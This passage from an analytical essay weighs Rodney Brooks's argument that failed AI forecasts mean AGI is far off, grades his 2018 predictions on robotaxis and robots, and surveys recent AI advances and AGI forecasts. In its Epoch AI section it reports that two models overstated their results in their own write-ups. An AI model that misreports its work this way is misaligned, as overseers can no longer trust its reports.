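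Brooks rejects the objection that conditions have changed since the early forecasts. In his 2025 scorecard, he imagines a reader saying that those forecasts failed because programs were worse and computers much weaker, but that this time is different. He replies that he has "a Second Coming to sell". When a commenter asked in August 2026 whether technologies now spread faster than they used to, Brooks answered that everyone in all his examples had made the same mistake.

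Brooks is right that saying things have changed proves nothing, since people could have said it in any decade. But people could also have given his reply in any decade, including the last one before a success. A forecast should therefore be judged by the reason given for thinking that things have changed. "Computers are much faster now" was already true in 1965, and the forecasts of the time still failed. If a machine now does something that every earlier machine failed to do, that is a new reason, and the failure of older reasons doesn't refute it.

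Brooks has a better answer to forecasts that rely on growing computing power. Brooks (2017) says he used to show research sponsors the storage on a $400 iPod, which doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256, because growth slowed once people could carry their whole music collection. He adds that progress in AI doesn't follow any such law. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took thirty years to succeed, and he says nobody predicted it. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that follow a smooth curve to AGI. But if breakthroughs are that hard to predict, nobody can be sure that the next one is decades away either.

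### Brooks's other reasons for expecting a long wait

Besides citing failed forecasts, Brooks compares human-level AI with other problems on which progress was slow in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916. In 1967, when lasers and computers were already in wide commercial use, the physicist Rainer Weiss sketched the method that eventually worked, but no one detected a wave until 2015. Controlled fusion has stayed out of reach for decades, and chemistry took millennia to develop even though people badly wanted to make gold.

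These examples show that a problem can take a very long time even when brilliant people work on it and know roughly what to do. They don't show that AGI is such a problem, because Brooks chose them for being slow. Nor do they support his forecast of "hundreds of years" on their own. Gravitational waves took 99 years from prediction to detection, and 99 years from the Dartmouth workshop is 2055. That forecast also depends on his judgment that human-level AI is much more complex than any of the other problems, which may be right but can't be established from the examples.

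His analogy with flight has the same weakness. Brooks compares the AI of about 2020 to the airplanes of 1910, and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Better airplanes would never have reached it, because the trip needed rockets, which work on different principles. This is a useful warning that steady improvement in one technique may not lead to AGI. But people landed on the Moon in 1969, only 59 years after 1910. Brooks would say that AI may face much stronger gravity than the Earth's, and that we don't know how strong. If we don't know, it could also be weaker, so his conclusion that the wait will be "a long, long time" doesn't follow. He admits that he started with the belief and then looked for an analogy to fit it.

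*AGI Has Been Delayed* makes a more rigorous argument, based on self-driving cars. Brooks reasons that a machine with human-level intelligence could drive a car, so AGI must take at least as long as the 30 to 50 years Chris Urmson gave for driverless cars, and probably much longer. The argument is valid if AGI includes the ability to drive, as it does on Brooks's definition.

Urmson's number is a problem because it is a forecast of how long it would take to put driverless cars on the roads in large numbers, which depends on money and on how long people keep their old cars, as well as on the technology. One of Brooks's readers found a fuller version, in which Urmson expected small-scale deployments within five years and then a phasing-in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that Urmson clearly meant cars able to drive anywhere without help, but Urmson doesn't say so in the quotations. In his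 post of August 2026, Brooks himself warns against confusing making a technology work with deploying it widely. He now reports that Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project, runs taxis with no driver in the car in several American cities, though remote staff still step in.

Even with the right number, the argument would show only that Urmson and the people who expect AGI sooner can't all be correct. It gives no reason to trust Urmson over them, and he once hoped driverless cars would be plentiful by 2020. Taken at face value, his range puts the earliest date for AGI between 2049 and 2069, well before 2300.

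Brooks is most convincing when he distinguishes performance from competence, as he had already done in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). If a stranger in a foreign city gives clear directions, it is reasonable to ask the same person how to pay for the bus. Brooks points out that this inference works for people because human abilities tend to come together, but that it fails for machines. The program that captioned the Frisbee photograph, for example, could only label more pictures. This explains the early hopes for chess well, since a person who plays great chess can usually do many other things, but a chess program can't.

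The argument undercuts one bad reason to think AGI is near, but it doesn't show that AGI is far off. It also has less force when people test a system's other abilities directly instead of guessing at them. For example, an LLM can correctly answer whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Brooks accepts that LLMs respond sensibly on almost any subject. But in 2025 he argued that they are often, in effect, looking up answers in their training text, and that users can't tell in advance which answers will be false. Researchers can test how reliable LLMs are and how well they handle unfamiliar problems without relying on the record of past forecasts.

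## How the argument is used, and how it has fared since 2018

Writers who take up Brooks's argument usually use it to cast doubt on things like job losses, AI investments or the dangers of AI. They seldom use it to estimate when AGI will arrive.

### The argument in use

Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, has written several columns about Brooks's yearly scorecard. Hiltzik (2024), in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, uses the version of the argument about waves of excitement. He quotes Brooks as saying that AI is following a "well worn hype cycle" and ends with Brooks's warning that another AI winter may be close. The warning is reasonable for investors, who can lose money when a wave of excitement ends even if most researchers never shared the excitement.

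In the same column, Hiltzik also cites Brooks to counter fears about AI. He describes Brooks as wary of people who leap from today's claims to robots taking over the Earth, then gives Brooks's prediction that no robot will seem as intelligent and faithful as a dog before 2048. But an AI system could be dangerous without resembling a dog or having a body. Earlier disappointments with weaker systems are also weak evidence about what a much stronger one would do.

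Two years later, Hiltzik (2026), in *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*, calls it "a mug's game" to believe promoters who say some technological nirvana is just around the corner. This claim is easier to defend because it is about people with something to sell, and doesn't depend on what AI researchers believed in 1960 or 1980.

Wladawsky-Berger uses the argument mainly to cast doubt on job losses. He repeats Brooks's claim that breathless predictions go back to the 1950s, but concludes that researchers have repeatedly underestimated how hard it is to bring AI products to market. Brooks's own sentence was about "people" and the secrets of intelligence, so Wladawsky-Berger changes both who made the mistake and what it was. He also quotes a more careful sentence from Brooks's 2017 essay, that AI was overestimated "in the 1960's, in the 1980's, and I believe again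 now". This is much closer to the historical record than the claim that the mistake was made seven decades in a row.

In an April 2024 Mind Matters article, *The AI Hype Machine Just Rolls On, Living on Exhaust*, the economist Gary Smith makes the same argument without mentioning Brooks. He begins with Simon's twenty-year forecast, which he misdates to 1965, and the disputed Minsky quotation from *Life*, which he presents as genuine. He says that equally optimistic predictions replaced these as they failed, but he cites no forecast of human-level AI made between 1970 and 2024. He concludes that AGI is still far off and that the boom in AI startups may end as badly as the dot-com bubble.

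Smith's recent example is Elon Musk, who said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of LLMs, points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that this did not come true. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and Marcus says he has just pushed back the date. The new forecast is a little different because it leaves out physical work, but Marcus still makes better use of past failures than Smith does, because a forecaster's own recent miss is better evidence about his next forecast than a stranger's miss in 1960. It isn't much evidence about anyone else's forecasts, though.

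People worried about AI risk have also examined the historical argument, as Muehlhauser and Davidson did for the Open Philanthropy Project. The post *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users share that worry, quotes an essay Brooks wrote in May 2025.

Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2026) takes a different view of the same history in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, though he isn't replying to Brooks. He discusses I. J. Good's 1964 paper on the "intelligence explosion". Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine have passed, but Kaufman finds the idea increasingly relevant. He cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which now estimates, because of recent progress in automating AI research, that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027.

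Failed forecasts don't refute Good's argument that a smart enough machine could design a better one, because the argument doesn't depend on when someone builds the first such machine. They can be a reason to think the danger is further away, but not that it isn't real.

### Brooks's 2018 predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published his own dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, which can be checked against what happened. He labelled them "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050, when he will be 95.

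In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well" but were a little too optimistic overall. The table shows the status of some of them at his mid-year review of 26 July 2026.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Brooks says it was LLMs, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with free choice of pickup and drop-off | No earlier than 2032 | A similar service in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote human help |
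| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product no earlier than 2030 | No lab demonstration |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No lab demonstration |
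| A conversational agent with long-term context | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Not achieved, in Brooks's judgment |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | No earlier than 2022, by 2026 | Both companies had paused their flights |

Most of these are "no earlier than" predictions, which can fail only if something happens sooner than Brooks expected. In July 2026 Brooks graded seven predictions before their dates had arrived. Six were of this kind, and he counted them as correct because the events had not happened and weren't about to. By that standard, predicting "no earlier than 2100" for all six would have been just as correct. The seventh was the prediction of frequent tourist flights by 2026. Brooks first says that events had proved it correct, but later admits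 that he was too optimistic.

Brooks doesn't always use the "no earlier than" label to excuse dates that were too early. He expects to mark his prediction of people on Mars no earlier than 2032 as "not wrong", but calls it wildly optimistic. He also says that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are "in real danger", although a prediction with that label can't fail by being too early. His comments are therefore a better guide to his accuracy than his grades, and they show that he usually expected robots and new vehicles to arrive sooner than they did.

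Brooks's predictions were still much more accurate than the car industry's. He keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that were circulating among executives in 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of them had come true.

The prediction of a "next big thing" is harder to grade. Brooks said in 2018 that people were already working on it and had already published papers about it. The main paper behind LLMs had come out in June 2017, and LLMs became widely known in 2023, so both the description and the date fit. He admits he had no idea it would be LLMs and was lucky with the date. As late as January 2023, he thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic AI.

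In a Hacker News discussion of the 2025 scorecard, the commenters sashank_1509 and benreesman (2025) defended Waymo's driving. The former also called the "next big thing" prediction clearly false, arguing that LLMs are deep learning on a larger scale and so can't be what came after it. Brooks himself explains in his 2026 scorecard that LLMs are built from the same kind of network with many more layers. He was right that something big would come along, but it was not clearly "beyond deep learning".

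### The robotaxi that came eight years early

The most important prediction Brooks may have gotten wrong concerns Waymo's taxi service. In his 2025 scorecard, he wrote that the service looked and felt like the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032, and that it had come "8 years earlier than I predicted". But he argued that it was not what people had been promised. Remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck, for example by telling one to go around a parked truck, and he cited reports that this happened every one or two miles. Passengers also have less choice of where to get out than in an ordinary taxi. He now has a grade called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like the real thing but fall short of it.

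Waymo told Hiltzik that staff may choose between possible paths for a car that needs help, but that the onboard system is always in control and "A human cannot tele-operate a Waymo vehicle." This is consistent with Brooks's claim that staff give advice and don't steer. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much that advice can matter. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but some stopped and requested confirmation. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

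The Hacker News critics thought Brooks could keep changing his standard for self-driving. One said he could still deny that the cars drove themselves even if they needed help only once in a thousand miles. Another thought it depended on how often they actually needed help, since a car that needs it every mile or two isn't self-driving, but one that needs it every 20 or 100 miles might be. Elsewhere in the thread, sashank_1509 argued to mvdtnz that Brooks had given himself "enough leeway" to claim success on a technicality.

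This complaint has some truth. In July 2026 Brooks relaxed his definition for the fifty-city prediction to count taxis with remote help as driverless. This makes it easier to prove him wrong, though he still expects to be right, since Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027. If he applied the same definition to the San Francisco prediction, he would clearly have been wrong. But he grades himself in public and reported the eight years himself, which few forecasters do.

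Brooks's record of predictions is good evidence that robots and new vehicles take longer to reach customers than their makers say. It is weaker evidence about AGI. His prediction closest to human-level AI is that no robot will understand people as well as a six-year-old does before 2050, so it can't be confirmed until then. His 2018 list also omits programming and mathematics, where AI has since advanced fastest.

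### Coders, scientists and robots

In January 2025 Brooks wrote that AI was not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job or replacing scientists. Less than two years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI labs and has proved some of the best-known open conjectures in mathematics. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes a proof by OpenAI's models of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November 2026.

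These results weaken Brooks's account of LLMs more than what he said about jobs. A model can't have proved these conjectures by looking up answers in its training text, as he thinks LLMs often do, because no answers existed. Debugging a program was also one of the seven abilities he considered very hard for the AI of 2018, and AI systems now do it routinely.

By January 2026, Brooks had partly changed his mind about AI coding tools. When he first tried ChatGPT, he was adapting a compiler to Apple's new chips, and ChatGPT made up plausible library functions. He now says that specialized coding assistants no longer cause programmers that sort of trouble and that there has been "real progress", though in a narrow field.

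His statements about jobs could still be right. A programmer also decides what to build, finds out what customers need and takes responsibility when something breaks, so a company can let AI write most of its code and still employ programmers. But this makes the number of employed programmers a poor measure of what AI can do, and if people keep their jobs because companies are slow to change, their continued employment isn't evidence that AGI is far away.

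AI has not taken over research either. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

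The forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027 depends on AI taking over AI research, and an AI that can prove conjectures won't necessarily be able to invent better training methods. A proof is right or wrong and a computer can check it, whereas a researcher looking for a better training method has to choose which experiments to run and interpret noisy results.

Brooks's prediction about humanoid robots has held up best. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang claimed in January 2026 that such robots would match human ability that year. In October, the most advanced robots could do complex tasks they had seen before but were very likely to fail at anything outside their training. One of the more promising signs was a model that nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, which it had not been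 trained to do.

Newman (2026) argues similarly in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that almost all the visible progress in AI as a whole is in work that can take place inside a computer. He warns against judging robots by demonstration videos, which may show the only success in a hundred attempts.

Brooks's rule of thumb is that a robot needs at least ten years of improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine. He thinks real work requires 99.99% to 99.9999%, which would take two to four decades. The rule comes from his experience building robots, and he offers no data for it.

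### Four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks gave a more general explanation of why impressive results need not change the economy soon. He distinguishes four processes that run at different speeds and thinks people make bad predictions by confusing them.

A new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. A "gold rush" often follows, with major improvements every six months or so. Hype moves even faster. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco buses in mid-2025, but a year later almost every AI advertisement on them was about agents.

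Widespread use takes longer. Brooks says even software typically needs twenty years or more, because businesses wait to see how it works for others or don't want to change how they operate. Development of Linux, a free operating system, began in 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Hardware is slower. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987, and Waymo's fleet is still tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco. Reshaping the world economy takes the longest. In his examples, such as electricity and container shipping, it took more than fifty years of large-scale use.

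This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment within a year or two. It also explains why AI can write most of a lab's code while many ordinary businesses have barely changed. But the leading labs reached this point about four years after ChatGPT arrived, much less than twenty. They are unusually eager to use their own products, so other companies may take far longer.

The argument is less informative about AGI. Only the first time scale covers making a technology work, and by Brooks's own account neural networks have already had sixty years of research. A lab could build AGI decades before AGI reshaped the economy. AGI might also spread faster than electricity and other earlier technologies did because, unlike them, it could do some of the work of installing itself, such as rewriting a company's old software. Brooks's historical examples don't show whether this would make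 much difference, since none of them involves a technology that could do people's intellectual work.

### Current forecasts of AGI

Some prominent researchers now expect AGI very soon. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

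Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65% (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026). Legg uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks people typically can. This is a much lower bar than Hassabis's, since hardly anyone could have discovered general relativity.

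Neither definition requires a machine to do physical work as well as a person, but Brooks's does. Legg could therefore be right about 2028 even if no machine had met Brooks's standard by then. Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind in 2010, so Brooks's remark that AI always seems close to people just entering the field doesn't explain their forecasts.

Brooks has become more willing to praise current methods. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, Brooks (8 November 2026) writes that neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by reward) are having "tremendous success after success". He compares them to steam power, which transformed the world repeatedly from 1712 until about 1900 but was no use for airplanes or rockets. Current methods may also run out, he says, but nobody knows when or how far they can go. This is more cautious than his earlier forecast of hundreds of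 years. Steam is an odd choice for a skeptic, since it produced major changes for almost two centuries.

In the same post, he says fusion power looks increasingly likely to become practical in the next ten to twenty years. In 2018 he had used fusion as an example of a forecast that kept failing, but he no longer treats those failures as a reason to expect another long wait.
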